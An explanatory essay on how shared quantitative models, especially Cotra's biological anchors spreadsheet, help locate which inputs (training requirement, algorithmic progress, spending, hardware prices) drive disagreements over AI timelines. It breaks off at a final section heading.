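# Shared quantitative models in disputes over AI timelines

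## How a shared model turns a dispute about dates into a dispute about inputs

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Many forecasters ask about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose impact is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Others ask when AI could do almost any job that people now do remotely, or when a leading AI company could manage without its human programmers. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. Readers then tend to quote the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached.

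These medians are far apart. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back at the landmark timeline forecast of the early 2020s, puts the present discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail eventually. Some forecasters have responded by running the same model with their own inputs to see which inputs account for the differences between their dates.

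### Why an argument about dates gets stuck

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch spent three hours trying to find out why they disagreed about AI timelines. Each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their written conversation, *AI Timelines* (2023), opens with their median estimates of how long it would be until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs: 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

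In the first exchange, Cotra pointed out that language models were poor at in-context learning (picking up a new skill from material in the prompt) and still failed on strange or hostile inputs. Kokotajlo replied that a large population of AI agents only needs to notice its errors and recover from them. Cotra agreed but still thought this would take longer than four years. Kokotajlo later wrote that he kept feeling that "we agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", which Cotra thought was basically right. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, said it was unclear how much of the gap their points explained, and in his summary he guessed that they explained some of it but not most.

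"In-context learning is bad" is a reason for a later date, but nobody in the conversation had a way to say how much later. It might add one year or ten. A forecaster reaches a date through a long calculation, done mostly in their head, and many different calculations can produce the same date.

### What a shared model consists of

A shared model is a quantitative model that each party to a dispute runs with its own inputs. Its parameters are the numbers a user can change without changing the equations. Its structure is the equations and the choice of which variables appear in them.

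METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as a simplification of someone else's model, reducing its 33 parameters to 8. The paper lists its parameter values, such as a fivefold yearly improvement in software efficiency as of January 2026, separately from the differences between the two models' equations. In METR's version, AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, whereas the original has a capability level at which AI does all the coding. Changing the values of the 8 parameters cannot remove that difference. Someone has to rewrite the equation or build a model that mixes both versions and lets the user weight them.

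Such models come in several forms. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which made the method common, came with a Python model and a spreadsheet version, and the forecasting platform Elicit displayed other people's estimates for its parameters. METR published a notebook, which combines text and runnable code in one document. The original, 33-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a web playground where visitors can change the forecasters' guesses and watch the dates move. Other modellers put their code in a public repository. A playground takes seconds to use but lets visitors change only the inputs, while a spreadsheet, notebook or repository also lets them change the equations. In any of these forms, a published model usually opens on its default settings, the inputs it shows before the user changes anything.

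Most timeline models count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The numbers are so large that forecasters talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP is three OOMs.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so forecasters use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. METR writes it as the product of compute and software efficiency, *C* × *S*. If a company uses 100 times the computation of the reference year, and its algorithms need only a tenth as much computation for a given result, its effective compute is 1,000 times that of the reference year, or three orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher.

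The training requirement is the computation needed to train a system that reaches the milestone. Nobody knows it, so forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution. Cotra based her estimate largely on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks time horizon is now a better basis. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The project's forecasters extrapolate METR's time-horizon measurements to the level at which they think AI could take over a company's coding, then estimate how much effective compute reaching that level would require.

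The last term is crux, a question whose answer would substantially change a disputant's forecast. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a more precise definition with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (one camp put the probability at 20%, the other at 0.12%). They looked for forecasting questions, due to resolve by 2030, that would change the participants' beliefs the most in expectation. By this measure, a question is a weak crux if one answer would overturn someone's forecast but hardly anyone expects that answer.

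People who use the same model can disagree about dates because they disagree about a single input. METR reports that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could by itself move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### The simplest compute model

Stripped of refinements, a compute-based forecast is one subtraction and one division:

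> years to the milestone = (required OOMs − present OOMs) / OOMs gained per year

The top of the fraction is the distance left to cover, and the bottom is the speed, meaning growth in effective compute from all sources: more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the computation used for leading training runs, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. It puts growth in effective compute from pretraining at more than tenfold a year, or above one OOM.

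The same sum works for things other than computation. The AI Futures Project tries it on money: if frontier AI companies take in about $20 billion a year and revenue grows 4.1 times annually, they reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is a distance of 3.7 OOMs at 0.61 OOM a year, or six years. (The forecasters give this some weight but not much, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.)

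Real models replace the constant speed with one that changes over time, because money and chips may run short or AI may start to accelerate its own development. They also replace the single requirement with a probability distribution. The simple version is still enough to show what happens when two people enter their own numbers.

Two hypothetical forecasters agree that effective compute is now 10^27 FLOP. Forecaster A thinks the milestone needs 10^36 FLOP and expects compute to grow by 0.5 OOM a year, so the remaining 9 OOMs would take 18 years. Forecaster B thinks it needs 10^31 FLOP and expects growth of 1 OOM a year, so the remaining 4 OOMs would take 4 years. Their forecasts are 14 years apart. The table gives the wait in years for every combination of their inputs.

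| | Growth of 0.5 OOM a year (A) | Growth of 1 OOM a year (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Requires 10^36 FLOP (A) | 18 | 9 |
| Requires 10^31 FLOP (B) | 8 | 4 |

Instead of arguing about "18 or 4", A and B can now argue about two narrower questions, how much computation the job takes and how fast the supply grows. The table also shows that comparing dates can be misleading. Someone with A's requirement and B's growth rate would say 9 years, and someone with B's requirement and A's growth rate would say 8. Those two would think they roughly agreed, although they differ on both inputs by exactly as much as A and B do.

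### How much of the gap belongs to each input

To find out which input accounts for more of the 14 years, one can start with A's inputs and swap in B's one at a time.

Swapping the growth rate first cuts A's 18 years to 9, and swapping the requirement then cuts 9 to 4. Growth accounts for 9 years of the gap and the requirement for 5, so growth looks like the main disagreement. But swapping the requirement first cuts 18 years to 8, and swapping the growth rate then cuts 8 to 4. In this order, the requirement accounts for 10 years and growth for only 4. The input that looks like the main disagreement therefore depends on the order of the swaps, even though nobody's views have changed.

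This happens because the inputs interact. Five OOMs of extra requirement add ten years at A's slow pace but only five at B's fast one, so the number of years attributed to the requirement depends on whose pace is in the model when the requirement is changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with bank stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, notes that swapping the inputs in any order accounts for the whole gap, but that the order can materially change each input's share. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an extreme case in which either of two features would be enough alone, so whichever is added first gets all the credit.

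The standard remedy is to average over all the orders. For A and B there are only two, so growth gets (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 years and the requirement gets (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a coalition. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses it to remove the same arbitrariness from a statistical problem, and notes that in the worst case the work doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four runs of the model, which are the four cells in the table. If two people differed on all 8 of METR's parameters, they would need 256 runs, and on all 33 in the AI Futures Model, about 8.6 billion. People who differ on only a few inputs need far fewer runs.

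When the wait is as simple to calculate as A's and B's, another solution is to compare ratios. A's wait is 4.5 times B's. A has 9 OOMs to cover and B has 4, a factor of 2.25, and A's pace is half of B's, a factor of 2. The two factors multiply to 4.5 in either order. This method works only when the equation is a plain division, so it fails if growth speeds up or slows down along the way.

Averages are also a poor guide to how a forecast would change in a conversation, where one person changes their mind about one input. If A comes to believe that 10^31 is enough, A's forecast shortens by ten years, from 18 to 8. If B comes to believe that 10^36 is needed, B's forecast lengthens by only five, from 4 to 9. The training requirement is therefore twice as large a crux for A as for B.

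### Three tests

The dispute between A and B was easy to diagnose because they agreed on the equation, entered numbers they believed, and differed only over those numbers. Real disputants may not meet all these conditions, so for any shared model it helps to ask whether the parties accept its structure, whether each party's inputs reproduce that party's own date, and whether evidence could settle the inputs on which they differ.

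In *AI Timelines*, Erdil differed from Kokotajlo and Cotra over whether to accept the model's structure. Kokotajlo immediately traced his disagreement with Cotra to a parameter, the training requirement, for which his distribution was a few OOMs lower than hers. Erdil could not point to such a parameter. He gave even odds that in 30 years he would think a compute-based model of this kind had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure that it did, he wrote, he would probably end up agreeing with Cotra about remote jobs. So the gap between her 13 years and his 40 came almost entirely from his doubt about the model, which they could not have discovered by comparing inputs.

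A review posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* takes the opposite view, that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on her model because it assumes so little. The reviewer argues that someone who believes data is the real bottleneck can still use the model by greatly raising the training requirement and replacing the trend for algorithms with one for data collection. The arithmetic works, but that person's "training requirement" no longer means what Cotra's does, so comparing the two numbers would make it look as if they disagree about computation when they don't.

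It is easy to check whether a forecaster's inputs reproduce their stated date, but people can easily forget to do it. Suppose A's inputs give 18 years but A, asked directly, says 25. The 25 is A's all-things-considered view, the forecast after allowing for what the model leaves out. The extra 7 years are residual disagreement, which no parameter explains. There can be good reasons for it. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasters' adjusted views next to the model's output with their parameters, and one forecaster lengthens his timeline partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. A match between inputs and date proves little if the forecaster chose the inputs with the date already in mind.

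Evidence can help settle a disagreement over an input only if both numbers answer the same question, and sometimes they don't. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares runs of one Epoch model with different parties' inputs, some from Epoch and some from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. The runs gave median arrival years for transformative AI of 2036, 2065 and 2052. Apart from Epoch's access to newer research and differences in how the questions were worded, the comparison gave little indication of why the inputs differed.

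The training requirement is hard to settle because nobody has yet trained the system in question. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo turned his dispute with Cotra into about as precise a question as it allows: how likely is it that 10^35 FLOP would have been enough for transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020? He read Cotra's distribution as saying roughly 50%, gave 90% himself, and calculated that an answer of 80% would make her median about ten years earlier. The question is an excellent crux, but his case for 90% is a set of thought experiments about what engineers might build with a trillion times more computation. Two years later, in the dialogue, Cotra pointed out that such numbers are hard to argue about because the difference between 25% and 50% on a scenario is a single bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere.

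Estimates differ even for the growth rate, which should be easier to agree on because past growth can be measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of the part that comes from better algorithms. One, based on 231 language models, is that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, or about 0.43 OOM a year. Another, based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, is about 0.51. A third, which counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale of training, is 0.04. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is nearly the half-OOM a year that separates A from B.

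If two forecasters disagree about the value of "OOMs (orders of magnitude) gained per year from algorithms", more data might not settle it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function of computation, *f*(*C*), so that the new method with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP matches the old one with *C*. If *f* rises with *C*, an algorithm that saves a little in a small training run saves a lot in a large one, and some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from companies running bigger experiments. The forecasters would then have to decide whether this input should be a single number at all, which is a question about the model's structure.

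## The biological anchors report and its spreadsheet

The training requirement that Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about comes from a model Cotra built in 2020, usually called Bio Anchors. Open Philanthropy had asked her to work out when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her report is over 200 pages long and still a draft, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes, but the main calculation fits in a spreadsheet with a few dozen inputs.

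The model estimates the year in which an AI project might be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. By a transformative model, Cotra meant a single model that would amount to transformative AI when run in many copies. Transformative AI would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. The calculation combines estimates of how much computation the training takes and how much a project can buy.

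### How much computation the training takes

Cotra estimated the training requirement by asking how much computation it took to produce the human brain, which already has general intelligence. This could mean the computation one brain does while a person grows up, or the computation done by all our ancestors' brains since the first neurons evolved. Cotra used six anchors, including both of these, gave each a probability distribution over FLOP, and combined the distributions using weights.

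Two of the anchors count computation directly. The lifetime anchor is the total computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the total performed by all ancestral brains, assuming that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

The other four use the brain only to estimate how much computation a finished model should need for each "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model reading at human speed, that is three or four words. The training requirement is then

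> F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the size of the neural network, counted in adjustable values. K and α describe how much more training data a larger network needs. H is the horizon length, the amount of data (in subjective seconds) that the model has to process before it gets useful feedback on how it is doing. This is a different quantity from METR's time horizon.

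Cotra thought the horizon length, H, could be anywhere from one to 10^9 subjective seconds (about 32 years), and she called it the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, it alone can change the compute requirement by nine orders of magnitude. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, each with its own neural network anchor. The genome anchor uses the same formula, but its network has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 7.5 × 10^8. It makes sense only with long horizons, because evolution gets so little feedback on whether a genome works.

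The table gives the medians and weights, along with Cotra's assumptions about how far better algorithms could reduce each requirement.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Anchor weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
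| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are too low. In the spreadsheet, this reserve shrinks from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100.

### How much computation a project can buy

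The last two columns of the table describe algorithmic progress. Cotra subtracts it from the compute required instead of adding it to the compute available, which is equivalent to counting effective compute. The compute available then depends on hardware prices and willingness to spend.

In Cotra's inputs, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years up to a limit of 10^24. She put the cost of the largest training run of 2025 at $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, describes Cotra's spending path after 2025. Spending doubles about every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and then grows with that economy at 3% a year. Hadshar objected that this path contains many assumptions and that $1 billion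 for 2025 looked too high.

For each year, the spreadsheet multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar to get the affordable computation, *C*. It then calculates

> P(affordable by year *t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*t*) × Pr(requirement of anchor *i* in year *t* ≤ *C*(*t*))

In words, it finds the chance that *C* is enough under each anchor, multiplies it by that anchor's weight, and adds up the results.

A rough version of the calculation is easy to do by hand. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2040, spending is about 180 times higher and hardware is 64 times cheaper, so the largest run can use about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Over the 20 years from 2020, the short-horizon requirement falls from 10^31 to about 10^29 FLOP, well within that budget. The medium-horizon requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31, still about six times more than the largest run can use. The long-horizon and evolution requirements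 are far out of reach. So by 2040 the model includes most of the probability from the anchors that require the least compute, but less than half from the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight.

Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the computation is affordable by 2050 is about 46%. The earlier Astral Codex Ten post gives the probability as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She suspected that the model was too optimistic about the near future, because regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck might cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

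Cotra warned when she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the structure and that many of the inputs were not firmly established. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that in 2020 the model gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, both close to her all-things-considered view at the time. By 2022 her median had moved to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

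### Same equations, other inputs

Kokotajlo was the model's most enthusiastic user and one of its first critics. In his review under the *Draft report*, he urged everyone to start from Cotra's model and compared it to a real climate model, as opposed to a line drawn through past temperatures. But he thought the distribution for the 2020 requirement should be lower, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected.

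Kokotajlo explained the first of these disagreements in "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which asks whether 10^35 FLOP would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) collects the debate, and Kokotajlo asked Aldred to add this post because it was the closest he had come to publicly rebutting Cotra. The table shows where Cotra's answer of roughly 50% comes from. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have medians below 10^35 and a combined weight of 35%. The medium-horizon anchor has a weight of 30% and a median just below 10^35, so a little over half of its weight counts too. To reach Kokotajlo's 90%, a forecaster has to take nearly all the weight off the long-horizon and evolution anchors and give up the 10% reserve, or argue that those anchors' estimates are far too high.

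In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made different changes. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had expected, and he cut the evolution anchor's weight by 7 percentage points, to 3%, because he considered evolutionary algorithms an inefficient way to search. The change in weight can shift the probability for any given year by at most 7 points. Faster algorithmic progress, however, lowers the compute requirement under every anchor, and lowers it further each year until progress reaches the ceiling.

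Kokotajlo later reported going through the whole spreadsheet, setting each parameter to the value he thought more accurate, and ending up with a median of something like 2030. He was speaking from memory and didn't list the values. His comment is in a thread under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a post that accuses Open Philanthropy of having relied on the biological anchors method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the method from the start.

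### The complaint that the model constrains nothing

Someone in the thread immediately questioned the value of the exercise. If the same spreadsheet gives 2030 for one person and 2050 for another, they asked, why not admit that each starts with a date and then looks for inputs that produce it? The range is even wider, since the inputs of a group of tournament forecasters give about 2090.

Kokotajlo answered that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and he welcomed this because using a model helps him state and refine his intuitions, and sometimes changes them.

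Another commenter brought up the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Drake's inputs gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million, and nobody has found another civilisation. Yet it is hard to point to a mistake in the equation. The range is wide because the inputs are poorly known, and the equation shows which quantities those are.

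A commenter in an earlier argument about the evolution anchor illustrated a limit of this defence with a deliberately silly model. The model has one input, N, and its output is the year 2022 + N. Suppose someone publishes a report with N = 1,000, forecasting AI for the year 3022, and a critic says that N should be 10. Replying that the spreadsheet already lets users choose their own N would not answer the critic. The freedom to change an input doesn't excuse a bad value for it, and in this case the model also adds nothing, because choosing N is the same as choosing the date.

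The complaint that the equations in Bio Anchors rule out very little is correct, but most of the inputs mean something apart from the date, so a particular set of published inputs can be proved wrong before that date arrives. The price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms can all be measured a few years later. Someone who reached 2030 by assuming that algorithms would become three times more efficient each year could be shown wrong by 2025, whereas nobody could check a lower training requirement so soon. Kokotajlo's 2030 is hard to assess because he reported the date without his inputs.

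Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the model on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out but still found the method useful. He treats the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound. He argues that if even a rerun of evolution might become affordable within a century or so, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is further off. This bound is consistent with both 2030 and 2050, so it does not help settle a disagreement between those dates.

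### What the 2026 retrospective found

By 2026, some of the inputs could be compared with real data. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited the model because its structure had held up well but its median no longer looked plausible. John Crox had used data from Epoch to compile a report card on a successor to Cotra's model, and Alexander took his figures from it.

Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of hardware, but she had ignored the trend toward longer training runs. Her biggest error was on algorithmic progress. She forecast that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had forecast 3.6-fold.

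It is possible to say how much of that shortfall belongs to algorithms. Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and the order in which one corrects them makes no difference. The forecast fell short by 0.47 OOM a year. Algorithmic progress accounts for 0.36 of that, or about three quarters. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation alone, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

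The simple formula from the previous section converts this into years. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which leaves 11.5 OOMs to the medium-horizon anchor's median. Closing that gap takes 21 years at the forecast rate, which gives 2041, and 11 years at the measured rate, which gives 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow down. She also set ceilings on algorithmic progress, which are easy to overlook. At a threefold gain each year, the three OOMs she allowed the medium-horizon anchor would run out in a little over six years. Correcting the rate in her spreadsheet without also raising the ceiling would therefore lose most of the correction.

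Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, the rate of algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. It found that by 2019 the best classifiers needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a landmark classifier of 2012, to match its performance. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

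She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. Researchers can optimise directly for a well-defined benchmark, she reasoned, but not for the cost of training a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language. She added that many readers would want to change the halving time, some of them in the opposite direction.

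This adjustment explains only part of the error. If Cotra had used the 16-month trend without adjusting it, the estimated gain from algorithms would have been 0.23 OOM a year instead of 0.11, which closes about a third of the gap to the measured 0.48. The rest comes from the choice of task. Alexander cites later research which found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an OOM between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, as they had by 2019 for matching AlexNet.

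A commenter in the Yudkowsky thread agreed that the timelines were too long, but thought the main reason was that the model leaves out AI speeding up AI research before transformative AI arrives. That would be a structural fault, since no input in the spreadsheet lets growth depend on how capable AI already is. Alexander replies that when Tom Davidson added such a feedback in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043, which still looks late. He adds that AI has barely begun to accelerate research, so the feedback can't explain why growth since 2020 beat the forecast. Crox's corrected inputs further moved the successor model's median to 2030. The structural change therefore accounts for 10 years and the input changes for 13, but making the changes in the other order might divide the 23 years differently, as with forecasters A and B.

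### How little the anchors mattered

Critics had focused much of their effort on the anchors, especially the stranger ones. In the debate that Aldred collected, four titles are about a single anchor, three of them about evolution, and no title mentions algorithmic progress. Some proposed corrections were enormous. One estimate put the evolution anchor at 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^41, including the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules.

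Alexander argues that almost none of this affected the answer. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so deleting all of them except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. Using the 10^60 estimate, for example, raises the evolution anchor's requirement by 19 orders of magnitude but removes very little probability, because that anchor has a weight of 10% and its requirement was already out of reach for most of the century.

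This shows that the median doesn't depend on the outer anchors, provided the forecaster keeps the middle one. The training requirement can still matter, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are 7 OOMs apart. In Cotra's inputs for 2025 to 2040, falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms close about 0.42 OOM a year, so moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one delays the date by about 17 years. At the measured rate of growth, the delay is about 7 years. The anchors looked unimportant in 2026 partly because growth had been faster than Cotra assumed. In 2020, for people who accepted Cotra's growth rates, the question Kokotajlo was arguing about could move the date by more than a decade.

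One critic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, had come close to the right target. He complained that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it continues indefinitely, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, including a rerun of evolution. Almost as an aside, he added that the forecast for algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

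Alexander rejects the complaint about Moore's Law. He says that any forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model is still useful for calculating a date. Later hardware prices supported him, since they were one of the inputs that Cotra got nearly right. But he thinks nostalgebraist was right about a general point, made as an aside, that turned out to matter more than the main argument. The point was that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers, and that some of those numbers were rough guesses.

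### Why the spreadsheet didn't flag the input

A sensitivity analysis is supposed to show which inputs a result depends on. Cotra did one informally, discussing which parameters mattered most and letting readers change them. Yet hardly anyone identified algorithmic progress as an important input, partly because of the form in which she entered it.

The training requirement went into the model as a wide probability distribution, whereas the halving times for algorithms and hardware prices went in as single numbers. Hobbhahn objected to this in 2022, in a passage that Alexander quotes, because it made the model overconfident. To see why it also hides an input, consider how analysts usually rank inputs when a model runs on distributions. They ask how much of the spread in the output each input causes. For small changes, and if the inputs are independent, the contribution of an input *x* to the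 variance of the arrival date *T* is approximately

> (∂*T*/∂*x*)² × Var(*x*)

The first factor is how strongly the date responds to the input, and the second is how uncertain the modeller is about that input. A fixed number has zero variance, so it contributes nothing, however strongly the date responds to it. The training requirement has a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude, so it comes out as the dominant source of uncertainty. That result correctly describes what the modeller entered, but it doesn't account for the error in a number that the modeller entered as certain and got wrong.

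The fixed values also made the range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as what Alexander considered the current median in 2026. If it had also treated the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain, the chance of an early date would have been higher.

Readers could still change a fixed value by hand, but the result then depends on how far they change it. The report itself included a plausible range from Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano, who knew an older survey of algorithmic progress in six fields and thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. In the simple calculation, with 11.5 OOMs to cover and the rest of the growth as Cotra forecast it, the wait is 21 years if the halving time is 36 months and 16 years if it is 13 months. This five-year difference would have been enough to show that the input deserved more study.

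Alexander thinks that a formal analysis with distributions would plausibly have identified the rate of algorithmic progress as crucial. It is more doubtful that the analysis would also have produced the right date. A 200% gain per year means that the compute requirement halves every 7.6 months, which cuts the wait to 12 or 13 years. The available evidence suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months, so a distribution based faithfully on that evidence would have given the true value very little probability.

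## Superforecasters' inputs in the biological anchors model

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran to collect forecasts about threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and related risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts after discussion.

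Three of the questions were about quantities close to the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image classifiers. In 2023 the Institute and Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for Cotra's model and ran it. Because the forecasters were answering separate questions, there is less reason to suspect them of choosing inputs to produce a date they already had in mind. They weren't entirely independent of Cotra, though, since some of the teams had read and cited her report.

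### The two sets of inputs

The superforecaster figures below are medians across the 31 or 32 people who answered each question. The last column gives the range between the Institute's most conservative and most aggressive versions, which the Institute treats as roughly a 90% confidence interval.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 (for 2025, as of 2020); 3.8 × 10^18 (as of 2022) | 7 × 10^17 (for 2024) | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
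| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Training requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

With the superforecasters' medians, the chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moves from 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs give about 2065, and their most conservative ones give a date after 2100. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, spending growth is the biggest cause of the difference, and most of the rest comes from how fast hardware gets cheaper.

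Cotra and many of the superforecasters estimated spending from different starting points. Cotra started from what a company could pay if it thought a transformative model was within reach. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a large company could borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value. She concluded that one project might spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Many superforecasters started from the cost of training runs at the time, which they put at around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. At their growth rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $35 million to about $130 million in 2040 and $300 million in 2050.

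Some teams also argued that better algorithms and cheaper chips would hold spending down, because companies would need less computation for the same result. Cotra's spreadsheet has separate inputs for algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending, so a user can speed up algorithmic progress without changing the budget.

### Questions that don't quite match the inputs

None of the tournament questions exactly matched an input to Cotra's model. For hardware, the Institute asked about the retail price of a widely used processor. Cotra wanted the price a big AI company pays, which she thought was two or three times lower. Her halving time also allowed for gains specific to machine learning, such as lower-precision arithmetic, which were irrelevant to the tournament question. Beyond the next few years, the two sides disagreed more directly, mainly about whether new technologies such as optical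 computing would make computation much cheaper. Cotra considered this the least reliable of her forecasts, especially after 2040.

The cost question was about 2024 and Cotra's input was about 2025, but the one-year gap can't account for a 29-fold difference. Even the fastest growth anyone had reported, a doubling every 3.6 months, would produce only a tenfold increase in a year.

The match is worst for algorithmic progress. The superforecasters predicted how much more efficiently researchers would train image classifiers by 2024 and 2030, and the Institute extended that rate to 2100 and applied it to transformative AI. Cotra had lengthened the halving time she took from similar data. When the Institute similarly lengthened the superforecasters' halving time, from 1.6 years to 2.7, the results hardly changed.

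The ceilings in Cotra's spreadsheet probably explain why. She capped the reduction for the medium-horizon anchor at three OOMs, or 10 halvings, which take 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. If the Institute kept her ceilings, the reduction would end long before 2090 at either rate. After that, only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets close the gap, together adding about 0.11 OOM a year with the superforecasters' inputs and 0.24 with Cotra's.

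### 35% in the model, 3.75% in the survey

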